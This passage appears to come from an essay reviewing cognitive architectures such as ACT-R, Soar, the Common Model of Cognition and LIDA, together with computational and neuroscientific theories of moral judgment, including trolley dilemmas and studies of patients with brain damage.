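where each t is the time since one use of the fact, d is the rate of decay and ln is the natural logarithm. Modellers normally set d to 0.5, which makes each term 1 divided by the square root of the elapsed time. The retrieval time is

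T = F e^(−B),

where F is a constant that converts activation into seconds.

Suppose F is 1 second and the student has used the fact 19 − 4 = 15 once 4 seconds ago and once 100 seconds ago. The first term is 1/√4 = 0.5 and the second is 1/√100 = 0.1. They add up to 0.6, so B = ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 and T = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 seconds. If the student had also used the fact 1 second ago, the sum would be 1.6 and the retrieval time would fall to about 0.63 seconds.

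Without that third use, the fact would fade. After another 100 seconds, the two uses would be 104 and 200 seconds old, the sum would be about 0.17 and retrieval would take nearly 6 seconds. Before then the student might fail to remember it at all. In the full theory, activation also includes noise and a contribution from whatever the person is currently thinking about, and retrieval fails if the total is below a threshold. If we leave out the contribution from context, the probability of success is

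P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − B)/s)),

where τ is the threshold and s is the amount of noise. With a threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, the student would have a 77% chance of remembering the fact at first and a 12% chance after the extra 100 seconds. The same quantity therefore predicts both how long people take and how often they fail.

Cooper and Peebles describe work by Anderson, Lebiere and others that also offers an argument for why a memory should work like this. It treats activation as the logarithm of the likelihood that a person will need a fact now. The history of the fact's use gives an initial estimate, which is then adjusted for similarity to the present situation. A memory that follows this rule is quickest to retrieve the facts a person is most likely to need. In Marr's terms, the equation belongs to the algorithmic level and the argument about likely need to the computational level.

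### Soar and the Common Model

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built the first version of Soar in the 1980s. Soar also uses if-then rules, but all the matching rules act at once. For 3x + 4 = 19, some rules might propose subtracting 4 from both sides while others propose dividing both sides by 3. Other rules add preferences, such as preferring subtraction to division here. Soar then carries out the most preferred proposal, so it makes one decision at a time even though many rules contribute to each decision.

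If no preference settles the choice, Soar treats the tie as a new problem. It might simulate each proposal to see which leads closer to a solution. It then stores the answer as a new rule, so it doesn't have to work it out again in a similar situation. Varma notes that ACT-R and Soar can both be seen as rational systems, but in different ways. ACT-R learns from statistics which actions are likely to succeed, while Soar ranks its options by preference and learns rules that speed up later problem solving.

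In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", later called the Common Model of Cognition. They compared Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's newer architecture, Sigma, and wrote down what they thought researchers agreed on. The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, declarative long-term memory and procedural long-term memory. Working memory connects the others, and perception can also affect action directly. In the model, the mind works in cycles of roughly 50 milliseconds. Each cycle selects a single deliberate act, but much can happen in parallel within it. Complex behaviour such as planning comes from long sequences of these cycles and does not need a separate component.

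*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) disputes the comparison with the Standard Model of particle physics that the name "standard model of the mind" invited. Physicists have symmetry laws that make their model predictive, and nobody has found an equivalent for the mind. Researchers may also disagree about which elements to include and in how much detail. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question the standard of evidence behind the claim that architectures are converging. Their worry is reasonable because agreement among three related architectures could reflect their common history. Rosenbloom and Laird worked on Soar together, and both Soar and ACT-R descend from the production systems that Newell and Simon used to model human problem solving.

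### What a theory of the task leaves out

Cooper and Peebles argue that explaining reasoning requires the vocabulary of memories, goals and rules that cognitive architectures provide. They argue against theories that stop at the computational level and against the hope of explaining reasoning by working up from the brain alone.

Their main examples of purely computational theories are Bayesian, meaning they use probability theory to work out how far evidence should change someone's expectations. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum gave a Bayesian account of word learning. Suppose a child hears an unfamiliar word applied to three dogs, all Dalmatians. The word might mean "dog" or "Dalmatian". If a tenth of dogs were Dalmatians, three dogs picked at random would all be Dalmatians only once in a thousand times, so "Dalmatian" explains the examples better. Xu and Tenenbaum wanted to explain how people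 generalise from examples without describing the psychological processes precisely.

Such a theory implies which conclusion the child should reach, but not how long she will take or which mistakes she will make. Cooper and Peebles add that it is hard to refute, because if people's answers differ from the theory's, its supporters can attribute the difference to limited memory or attention. Cooper and Peebles take this point from Bradley Franks, who made it about theories of competence, which describe an ability apart from the limits on its use. They accept that a theory can be worthwhile without being strictly falsifiable, but think the limits need a theory of their own.

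Bayesian theorists partly explain people's errors by proposing that people approximate the correct probabilities from only a few samples, much as someone might judge the odds of rain by recalling a handful of similar days. If one outcome has a probability of 70% and a person goes by the majority of three samples, she will choose it about 78% of the time. With a hundred samples, she would almost always choose it.

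Cooper and Peebles welcome this but think it doesn't go far enough. "Drawing samples" doesn't specify where the samples come from or what limits their number, so many different algorithms fit the description. They prefer an approach called computational rationality, in which researchers ask what behaviour would be best for someone with a particular architecture and its limits. For example, a student who needs 6 seconds to recall 19 − 4 might do better to count, and this approach can explain why she would count.

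### Why brain scans have not settled how people reason

Most of the imaging evidence about reasoning comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Cooper and Peebles reported in 2015 that many regions in the frontal and parietal lobes become active across a range of reasoning tasks, but they judged that these findings could not convincingly distinguish between existing theories of how people reason. Max Coltheart had reached a similar conclusion about imaging in general, after examining six cases in which researchers tried and failed to use it to choose between psychological theories. He did not claim that imaging was incapable of this in principle.

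Vinod Goel argued from brain imaging that people use separate brain systems for familiar and unfamiliar material, for problems where their beliefs conflict with the logic, and for certain and uncertain information, and that psychologists should revise their theories to match. Cooper and Peebles reply that the imaging evidence for these divisions is far from conclusive and that the idea of two reasoning systems is older than the scans. Psychologists were already drawing the same distinctions from behaviour in the early 1980s.

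Part of the difficulty is reverse inference, or inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. A region may contribute to several processes, and one process may involve several regions. Suppose a region is active in 80% of studies of working memory and in 40% of other studies, and that half of all studies concern working memory. If a new scan shows activity there, the probability that working memory was involved is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. This is higher than the 50% probability before the scan, but it still leaves a one-in-three chance of error, even though the region is active in most working memory studies.

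Tal Yarkoni and colleagues addressed the problem with a large database in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). Their software collected the brain locations reported in published studies, linked them to keywords in the articles, and learned which patterns of activity went with which keywords. Cooper and Peebles cite the finding that the software could use these patterns to distinguish studies of "attention" from studies of "executive" function with an average accuracy of 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

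That is statistically well above chance, but the method would still misclassify about one study in three. The figure is also for only one pair of keywords, and a difficult one, because tasks that require executive control generally require attention as well. Cooper and Peebles's more basic objection, which would hold even at 100% accuracy, is that the method can show where in the brain a process happens but not how the neurons there carry it out. The method also relies on how psychologists happen to use the words "attention" and "executive", without defining either.

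Some researchers recommend two ways to learn more from studying the brain. The first is to study people with brain damage as well as scanning healthy people. These methods rely on different assumptions, so when they agree on what a region does, they are unlikely to share an error. The second is to start with a model of the task, built in a cognitive architecture, that predicts when each component should be active.

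ACT-R used to have one goal buffer, which held both the person's current intention and the state of the problem. For 3x + 4 = 19, the buffer would have held both the equation and the plan to deal with the 4 first. Anderson's group compared changes in this buffer with fMRI data. Changes in the intention correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, while changes in the problem correlated with activity in a parietal region. Anderson therefore kept the intention in the goal buffer and moved the state of the problem, such as the equation, to a new imaginal buffer.

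So evidence from the brain improved a psychological theory, as defenders of lower-level explanation would expect. But the researchers needed a model to know when the intention and the equation should each change. Without it, the scans would only have shown two active regions. In related work on children learning algebra, the group's model also accounted for how activity in different regions changed with practice. Cooper and Peebles admit that the matching between modules and regions is crude. When they wrote, some parts of the brain had no module in ACT-R, and in the theory the left and right sides always did the same thing.

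They also ask what would happen if neuroscientists fully traced how a simple response arises, from the first sensory neurons to the muscles. They think this account could explain what people have in common only if it left out what is peculiar to one person's brain. They believe that goals and other cognitive states really cause behaviour, but concede that this may be more an article of faith than an established fact.

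### When different models fit the same behaviour

The most serious objection to describing reasoning with cognitive architectures is that the available data may not show which of several proposed mechanisms is the real one, a problem known as identifiability. If very different models predict the same behaviour, a model's good fit is weak evidence that people have the memories and rules it proposes.

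Three different kinds of model fitted the results of the experiment with imaginary patients, which Richard Cooper published with Peter Yule and John Fox in 2003. Participants could only guess at first, but learned from feedback which symptoms tended to go with which diseases. The researchers encouraged them to ask as few questions as possible, so a good diagnostician had to choose the most informative question each time. Each model needed its own extra assumptions to behave as the participants did.

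| Model | How it learns | What it needed in order to match people |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Updates the probability of each symptom given each disease | Initial probabilities below 0.5, and a bias towards questions that would confirm its current guess |
| Associationist | Strengthens or weakens links between symptoms and diseases | Strongly negative links at the start, and noise that made recent trials count for more |
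| Hypothesis-testing | Adopts a possible rule and checks it | A strategy of seeking confirmation, and a working memory that fades |

Cooper and Peebles use this result to challenge Xu and Tenenbaum's argument that their Bayesian model explained word learning better than the alternatives. With suitable starting values and memory limits, the alternatives might have fit the data too. But the result is equally a problem for supporters of architectures, because they also use how well their models fit as evidence.

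Anderson had made a more general argument in 1978, during the dispute over whether mental images are like pictures or like descriptions. Suppose a theory uses pictures and a process P that changes one picture into another. If every picture can be translated into a description without losing anything, we can construct a rival theory that uses only descriptions. Its process translates a description back into a picture, applies P and translates the result into a description. The rival will always give the same answers, and Anderson argued that it could often be made to take the same time. For example, a picture theory might explain the mental rotation experiments by turning an image ten degrees at a time. A description theory could update a list of coordinates ten degrees at a time, and both would take twice as long for twice the angle.

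The same difficulty affects the question of whether the mind does one thing at a time. Suppose people take 40 milliseconds longer to search a memorised list for each extra item. They may be checking the items one after another, or checking them all at once by splitting a fixed amount of effort among them, so that each check takes longer when there are more items. Either way, three items take 120 milliseconds. Varma cites proofs that models with opposite mechanisms can match each other like this, and adds that most architectures can in principle compute the same functions, so testing what they can do won't distinguish them either.

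Pylyshyn answered Anderson's argument by objecting that an imitation may need to be more complicated than the original. The objection is fair against the translating theory, which has to contain its whole rival. It would be weaker against the coordinate list, which does not look more complicated than a picture.

Defenders of architectures usually reply that a single architecture has to fit many tasks. In the 1970s, Newell had urged psychologists to stop testing isolated hypotheses and build unified theories. Cooper and his colleagues could give each of their models whatever extra assumptions it needed for diagnosing patients, but ACT-R modellers normally have to use the same decay rate, 0.5, for diagnosis, algebra and memorising a list. If diagnosis required a much faster decay, the algebra model would lose equations halfway through a problem. A wrong architecture is therefore less likely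 to fit fifty tasks than one.

This reply is partly right. The architecture limits the modeller's choices, but she must still decide which rules and facts a person brings to the task. Cooper and Peebles acknowledge that an architecture does not normally determine a single model of a task. Two students with identical memories, for example, might solve an equation by different methods. If one whole architecture can imitate another, fitting both to more tasks will not always distinguish them.

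Behaviour can still rule out some theories. Varma's example is the perceptron, an early neural network that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. People can learn that a mushroom is safe if it is red or spotted but not both, whereas a perceptron can't. A mushroom with neither feature scores zero and has to fail, so the threshold can't be below zero. Redness and spots each have to exceed the threshold alone, so a mushroom with both scores even higher and wrongly passes. Researchers could therefore reject the perceptron as an architecture for human concept learning.

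For harder cases, Newell proposed a different standard, which he took from the philosopher Imre Lakatos and which Cooper later developed. Researchers keep an architecture's central assumptions while revising the rest, and they judge it over many years by whether the revisions lead to new discoveries. By this standard, dividing ACT-R's goal buffer was a normal step in the architecture's development. Anderson concluded in 1978 that only decisive physiological evidence would settle the question about mental images, so evidence from the brain ought to help with architectures as well.

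### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

*Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (Stocco, Sibert and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the Common Model describes how large parts of the brain influence each other. The team included Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who had proposed the model. They used fMRI scans of 200 people performing seven tasks that involved different kinds of thinking, and matched each of the model's five components to a brain region. Working memory, for example, corresponded to the prefrontal cortex, and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

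They then used a technique called dynamic causal modelling. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give its basic equation as

dy/dt = Ay + Cx.

Here, y lists the activity in each region, and dy/dt is how quickly that activity is changing. The table A contains the influence of each region on every other, x describes the events in the task, and C contains the effects of those events on the regions. If activity in the perceptual region is 2 and its influence on the working memory region is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the rate at which activity there changes. An architecture determines which regions have no direct connection, and the entries in A for those connections must be zero. The software estimates the rest from the scans.

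Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six other ways of connecting the same five regions. Three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which all communication passes through one region (the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe). The other three were hierarchies that run from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at different points. The Common Model did far better than all six, both on each task and across all tasks together.

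Sibert and colleagues later repeated the comparison with scans of 168 people resting with their eyes open. Because there was no task to supply the events, they used slow waves of several frequencies in place of x. The Common Model again gave the best account. They concluded that the brain has a general structure of connections that operates both during tasks and at rest. Because the finding also covers rest, it is less specific to reasoning.

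These results support the Common Model's pattern of connections more than its account of what the components do. The equation has terms for activity and influences but none for rules, goals or facts. A different theory with the same connections would have fitted equally well, so the test could not distinguish ACT-R from Soar. Sibert and colleagues note that the alternatives were not exact versions of other cognitive architectures, and that the Common Model is itself roughly a hub-and-spoke design centred on working memory, with a direct link from perception to action. The technique may also be less reliable when researchers choose regions based on a theory, as they did here, because a task may only weakly affect some of those regions.

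The technique can only compare the models that researchers give it, so a better pattern of connections may exist outside the seven that the team tried. *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* describes a way to avoid this limitation by testing every possible causal connection between the five components. Adding components makes the problem harder. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* (2024) concludes that as the Common Model expands, researchers will need new methods to handle the larger networks and compare the alternatives.

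### What each level does for the scientist

Varma thinks architectures are hard to compare partly because researchers overlook how a level of description helps the people who use it. He distinguishes a level's objective meaning, which is how it helps a model match the facts about cognition, from its subjective meaning, which is how it helps scientists understand cognition. At his lowest level, neural processes combine into the mind's elementary operations, so this level is at the upper edge of Marr's implementation level.

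| Varma's level | What it contributes to a model | What it contributes to a scientist's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A specification of which outputs should follow from which inputs | A general style of thinking, such as choosing the best action or satisfying many constraints at once |
| Middle | Data structures and algorithms | Standard solutions to problems that modellers often meet |
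| Lowest | Basic representations, operations and scheduling | A view of what thoughts are made of |

Researchers can interpret similar mechanisms differently in different cognitive architectures. ACT-R and 4CAPS both have production rules that match the contents of memory and change them. Researchers who use ACT-R think of a rule as a step towards a goal, while those who use 4CAPS think of it as a constraint that strengthens ideas that agree with each other and suppresses ideas that conflict.

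At the middle level, Varma's examples come from neural networks. One standard solution, called conjunctive coding, uses a separate unit for each combination of features. With three colours and four shapes, a network would need twelve units, including one for "red square". Another solution, called starting small, helps a network learn sentences that contain other sentences, such as "the dog that the cat chased ran away". The modeller trains the network mainly on simple sentences at first and adds more complex ones later.

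Varma uses these examples to argue against reduction, meaning the replacement of higher-level theories with lower-level ones. He thinks this would lose information. Someone who read only a list of training sentences and weight changes might dismiss the gradual increase in difficulty as a programmer's trick, and would miss the theory of learning behind it. He also thinks there is no single correct reduction, because ACT-R and Soar produce rational choices from quite different basic operations.

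A defender of lower-level explanation could accept both points. The human brain presumably produces its choices in some particular way, and scientists could still find out which, even if two programs do it differently. On Varma's account, scientists would mostly lose convenience and insight in a reduction. His argument is therefore a better reason to keep using higher-level theories than to think they describe something the lower level leaves out.

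Varma is more persuasive when he argues for choosing a level to suit the question. He recommends lower levels for quick processes, such as recognising a word, and higher levels for slow ones, such as solving a problem. A description at too high a level leaves out how a process unfolds from moment to moment, but a modeller who goes too low has to invent details that no experiment can check. Physicists also use more than one level, and still talk about temperature even though they explained the laws of heat in terms of moving molecules in the nineteenth century.

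The right level can also differ between architectures. Psychologists have long argued whether production rules or neural networks better explain how people understand sentences, and they have often compared rules directly with weighted connections. Varma thinks this comparison is unfair to the networks. Production rules can handle a sentence inside another sentence with their basic operations, whereas a network needs a middle-level technique such as "starting small". He would compare the rules with that technique, and he thinks earlier contests were indecisive largely because researchers did not do this.

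## Describing moral decisions in the terms of a cognitive architecture

*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) argues that people make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms they use for other decisions. Even so, someone facing a moral decision may not know what would count as a solution, whereas a student solving 3x + 4 = 19 does. The facts may be unclear, the consequences may be hard to predict, or two of the person's values may conflict.

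They also argue against looking for a single source of moral judgment. Different philosophers and cognitive scientists had emphasised reasoning, moral feelings, intuitions, rules of thumb or an inborn moral grammar, but had done little work on how these might operate together in one mind. Wallach and colleagues therefore want a description of the whole architecture, including perception, memory, attention and feeling. Their definition of an ethical decision covers long deliberation about a dilemma as well as habits and quick reactions that express a person's values.

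Some evidence counts against shared mechanisms. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby studied a reasoning puzzle in which people check whether a rule has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports that people make predictable mistakes when the rule links numbers and colours, but fewer when it sets a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that moral judgment evolved as a specialised capacity. Wallach and colleagues could accept this, since they expect some moral decisions to need additional mechanisms. But their claim will be hard to test until someone specifies which decisions need them.

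### The global workspace and LIDA's cycle

Wallach and colleagues build on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars thought of the nervous system as many specialised processes running at once. Groups of these processes compete for attention, and the winning group's information enters the global workspace, a mental store that broadcasts its contents to all the other processes. A driver may be steering, chatting and planning dinner when she hears a siren. Once the siren gets her attention, the processes that check the mirror, recall the traffic rules and move her foot can all respond to it. Baars took the contents of the workspace to be what the person is conscious of, at least if consciousness is defined by what it does.

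Several teams have written programs based on the theory, and researchers have since reported a structure resembling a workspace inside a language model. Stan Franklin's team at the University of Memphis developed LIDA, a cognitive architecture that repeats the following cycle:

1. Detectors pick out simple features of what the agent senses, and perceptual memory uses them to recognise objects, situations and feelings.
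2. The results enter a workspace, where they call up memories of related events.
3. Small special-purpose programs called codelets assemble all this into a model of the current situation.
4. Other codelets, called attention codelets, each select a part of the model and compete to bring it to consciousness.
5. LIDA broadcasts the winning part to the whole system.
6. Procedural memory contains templates that each list an action, the context it suits and the result to expect. Templates that fit the broadcast become candidates, and LIDA carries out one of them.

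A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, but successive cycles overlap, so Wallach and colleagues estimate that people complete five to ten per second. They cite neuroscience findings consistent with such a cycle but acknowledge that none is conclusive. A single cycle is enough for most actions, such as turning left at a familiar junction, while planning a route to the airport takes many.

LIDA has no separate component for morality. It represents each feeling as an item in perceptual memory with a positive or negative value, and the agent's values consist of the feelings it has learned to associate with people, objects and actions. Feelings help information win the competition for attention, and then make some actions more likely than others. These learned values aren't necessarily good. Wallach and colleagues warn that an agent can become prejudiced by learning to associate negative feelings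 with anyone outside its own group.

### Copying Photoshop

Wallach and colleagues show how LIDA would deliberate using the example of an employee who has learned to use Photoshop, an expensive image editor, at work and feels the urge to copy it onto her home computer. They adapt William James's 1890 description of deliberate choice as a contest between ideas that propose an action, object to it or support it. In LIDA, attention codelets take these roles.

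A proposer first wins the competition for attention, so the idea of copying Photoshop comes to mind. The broadcast of this idea activates a template for deliberation, which writes the proposal into the workspace and starts a timekeeper. If its timer ran out now, the employee would almost certainly copy the program. But she associates copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory. An objector combines the rule with the proposal to form the thought that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When this thought wins the competition for attention, it stops and resets the timer.

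Next, a supporter points out that she would use the program for projects that benefit her employer, who owns the software, and the timer starts again. Another objector responds that she would also use it for personal projects, and the argument continues. In this account, a moral rule affects the decision by coming to mind and stopping the timer.

Such an argument could go on forever, so LIDA has ways to end it. Each idea becomes weaker whenever it comes to mind, and each restart of the timer is shorter than the last. Suppose the timer starts at ten cycles, each restart is two cycles shorter, and the same objection returns seven cycles into each countdown. The objection will stop the countdowns of ten and eight cycles, but the third lasts only six, so the employee copies the program although nobody has answered the objection. A stronger rule might outlast the proposal and force her to think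 of something better, such as asking her employer to buy a second licence.

This seems a fair description of how people give in to temptation. LIDA describes what ends a deliberation, and that may have little to do with which side had the better argument.

If the employee often applies the rule to similar cases, she may stop needing to deliberate. Perceptual memory can learn each time the rule comes to mind, and it may eventually form a new category that amounts to "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it". The category becomes linked to negative feelings. When she later sees a program she might copy, recognising that the situation fits this category inhibits the proposers before they suggest anything. If she often meets licences that allow a second installation at home, she can also learn to copy automatically in those cases, provided that she has deliberated and decided to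 copy at least once. New situations prompt deliberation because no learned response fits them.

The Photoshop example is a detailed hypothesis, and Wallach and colleagues do not report running it on a computer. Franklin's team had built IDA, LIDA's predecessor, which found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of their tours of duty. By 2010 parts of LIDA were running, and others existed only as designs. Nobody had yet designed the mechanism for learning what to attend to, or attention codelets that respond to morally relevant information such as distress in someone's face. LIDA also could not reason about other people's beliefs and intentions. Wallach and colleagues ask whether proposers and objectors are too simple to capture how moral rules conflict.

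They call LIDA morally neutral, because an agent with this architecture could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. The architecture alone doesn't predict whether the employee will copy Photoshop. A modeller would first have to specify her rules, her feelings and their strength, just as an ACT-R modeller has to supply a student's knowledge of algebra. LIDA can explain how an honest employee and a dishonest one reach different decisions with the same architecture, but it gives little indication of which is typical.

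### A moral theory that computes a verdict

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), call for more definite theories of moral judgment, complaining that many current ones are stated in words and predict only that people will make some choice more often in one situation than in another. They propose to study ethics as Marr studied vision, by looking for an algorithm that turns a precise description of a case into a precise judgment. They hope this will help engineers build machines that behave acceptably, and that building the machines will expose gaps in theories of human morality.

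Awad and colleagues' main evidence for the approach is its success in vision, including neural networks that classify objects and detect skin cancer. But engineers can train such networks without Marr's kind of analysis, as Poggio noted, so their success doesn't show the analysis was necessary. Awad and colleagues also focus more on how inputs become outputs than on Marr's question of why that is the right thing to compute. We could answer that question for a cash register with facts about shopping, but in ethics people disagree about the answer.

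John Mikhail, who co-wrote *Computational ethics*, had already developed the kind of theory the paper calls for. He based it on Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with the basic structure of grammar and their culture determines which language they learn. Mikhail proposes that people are also born with a moral grammar, whose rules they apply without being able to state them.

The standard test cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. On Mikhail's theory, an observer first works out the order of events and what causes what, then which effects are good or bad, and then which effects the agent intends as ends or means and which are only side effects. Finally, she applies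 rules against deliberately striking or killing people, and the principle of double effect. This principle permits a harmful act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it and the good could not be achieved with less harm. In the switch case, the man's death is a side effect, since the five would survive even without him there. In the footbridge case, striking the man is the means of saving the five, so the principle does not permit it.

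The psychologist Fiery Cushman gives a different explanation, which relies on two systems for learning what to do. One attaches values to actions according to how they have turned out before. The other predicts the outcomes of each action and values those. The first can work much like ACT-R's utilities, which move part of the way towards each new reward. Suppose the value a child attaches to pushing people starts at a neutral 0. Each time she pushes someone, she gets a scolding worth −10, and the value moves a fifth of the way towards −10. After three scoldings, the value is −4.88. She will then feel reluctant to push anyone, even when pushing would help.

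In the footbridge case, the outcome system assigns a higher value to pushing than to not pushing, because one death is better than five, but the action system assigns pushing a strongly negative value. Few people have learned to dread flipping switches, so the outcome system usually determines the decision in the switch case.

Both theories fit these two cases, but they make different predictions about a third. In this case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a heavy man standing on the loop. His death is the means of saving them, as on the footbridge, but the action is still flipping a switch. Mikhail and Cushman were both on a team that put all three cases to people in an online survey, published in 2007.

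| | Switch, man on the side track | Push from the footbridge | Switch, man on the loop stops the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Outcome values alone | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Action and outcome values | Permitted | Usually forbidden | Permitted |
| People who permitted it | About 85% | About 12% | About 56% |

The result for the loop partly supports both theories. In another version, the man on the loop stood in front of a heavy object that would stop the trolley anyway, and about 72% permitted flipping the switch. The difference between 56% and 72% suggests that people care whether a harm is a means or a side effect, as Mikhail holds. But the man on the loop is as much a means as the man on the footbridge, so the much larger difference between 56% for the loop and 12% for the footbridge suggests that people care even more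 about something else, perhaps the act of pushing. LIDA could model either pattern, since a modeller could give an agent a rule about using people as means, a strong feeling about pushing them, or both.

Moral grammar faces another difficulty, because judgments about intention may depend on morality. Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will affect the environment, and who says he doesn't care about that effect. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, 77% said he didn't help it intentionally. People who use intentions to reach a moral verdict should presumably judge the intention first. Mikhail's theory can partly accommodate this finding, because in it people classify effects as good or bad before they consider intentions. It still needs to explain why a bad side effect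 seems more intentional than a good one.

### Churchland's alternative to rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that moral skill is trained recognition and has little to do with applying rules. In his account, the brain carries out this recognition by passing patterns of activity through vast numbers of connections between neurons, and a person's moral knowledge consists of the strengths of those connections.

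He explains the idea with an artificial network that learns to recognise faces. The network has a layer of units between its input and its output, and each photograph produces a pattern of activity across this layer. We can treat the pattern as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The points are in no useful order at first, but training changes the connections until faces occupy one region and everything else another. The region for faces divides into areas for men and women, which contain smaller areas for particular people. The network compares each new image with the typical examples it has learned, so it doesn't need a written definition of a face.

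Churchland suggests that a moral education organises a similar space in the brain. This space separates actions that matter morally from those that do not, and good actions from bad ones, with further regions for lying, cheating and stealing. A case is ambiguous when it resembles two typical examples that call for different responses. A loyal friend who overhears a hurtful remark may see a chance to be honest or a chance to spare someone's feelings. When people argue about a case, they point to the features that make it look more like their favoured example. Churchland also infers that nobody can acquire a good character overnight by adopting a set of principles, since adjusting so many connections takes years.

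Part of this account fits what people say about their own judgments. Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who commit incest but take careful precautions against pregnancy. Many condemned the siblings because a child might have birth defects. When reminded of the precautions, they said that it was simply wrong even though they didn't know why. This suggests that they hadn't reasoned from a rule, since they should then have been able to state it. Mikhail can also explain the result, because people who speak grammatically often can't state the rules of grammar either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prevailing view is that people make many moral judgments instantly but can also reason their way to new ones.

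Churchland and the supporters of LIDA disagree less than they first appear to. Once the employee has learned to recognise unlicensed copying at a glance, LIDA's description of her is close to Churchland's. They differ about how she learned to do this, because in LIDA she began with an explicit rule, and about what happens when a case is new. Churchland's account has the advantage of explaining how someone could learn from examples that nobody has put into words. It is harder to see how the same network lets her notice that "thou shalt not steal" applies to copying a file, which is so unlike ordinary theft, or how she remembers the rule while she considers a counterargument.

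Churchland's description is also partly high-level. He explains judgments by patterns of neural activity but identifies those patterns by what they stand for, such as lying or betrayal. A list of connection strengths without those labels would be like a list of the till's voltages without the prices.

### Brain damage and a serotonin drug

Studies that change the brain, or compare people whose brains differ, are better evidence for the lower level. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is important for emotion. The patients mostly had normal intelligence and still knew society's moral rules, but they showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. The study compared them with twelve people who had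 damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve who had no brain damage.

Everyone answered questions about 50 imaginary scenarios: 18 that had nothing to do with morality, 11 "impersonal" dilemmas such as the trolley switch, and 21 "personal" ones such as the footbridge. A separate group of ten people rated the actions in the personal dilemmas as much more emotional, with an average of 5.9 out of 7 compared with 3.0. If emotion helps cause moral judgments, the patients should have judged the personal dilemmas abnormally and the others normally. The researchers cite Mikhail and Marc Hauser for the opposing view, that people judge first and the emotion follows. If that view is right, the patients should have given normal answers throughout.

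The patients differed only on the personal dilemmas, where they were more willing to accept the harmful action. The researchers divided these dilemmas by how much the comparison groups agreed. In eight of them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost everyone in the comparison groups said no, and so did all the patients. In the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the people without brain damage. If half of the people without brain damage accepted an action, about 82% of the patients would accept it.

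With six patients, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the 4.7 only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. "Yes" meant performing the action in every scenario, but a general tendency to agree is unlikely to explain the answers, because all the patients said no in eight cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later studies of brain damage have had varied results.

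Koenigs and colleagues explain their finding by suggesting that the patients lack the usual emotional reaction to harming someone, and so rely on explicit norms in favour of promoting everyone's welfare and against harming others. "Norm" and "emotional reaction" are high-level terms, but the explanation is incomplete even at that level. Both norms imply that a parent should not abandon a baby, but they conflict in the hard cases, and Koenigs and colleagues don't explain why the patients would then put welfare first.

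Cushman's theory could fill this gap if the damage had weakened the values attached to actions and spared those attached to outcomes. But a defender of moral grammar could offer another explanation. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this damage tend to ignore intentions when they judge attempted or accidental harm. Someone who ignores intentions can't distinguish a means from a side effect, so she might treat the footbridge like the switch. She would still condemn abandoning the baby, because no greater good outweighs the harm. The location of the damage does not show which explanation is right.

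Other results complicate the idea that less emotion leads to more concern for outcomes. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split some money, and the other either accepts or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers unusually often, although refusing costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger, which a direct provocation can trigger even in people whose sympathy for others is weak. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, another review, concludes that a simple account based on altered emotional responsiveness won't work. It adds that the game involves real money, whereas nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge.

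McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. They accepted harming one person to save others less often than the comparison group did, and their skin responses showed stronger emotional arousal. This supports a role for emotion, but it also suggests that judging a dilemma depends on memory or imagination, which fits Wallach and colleagues' view that many mechanisms contribute.

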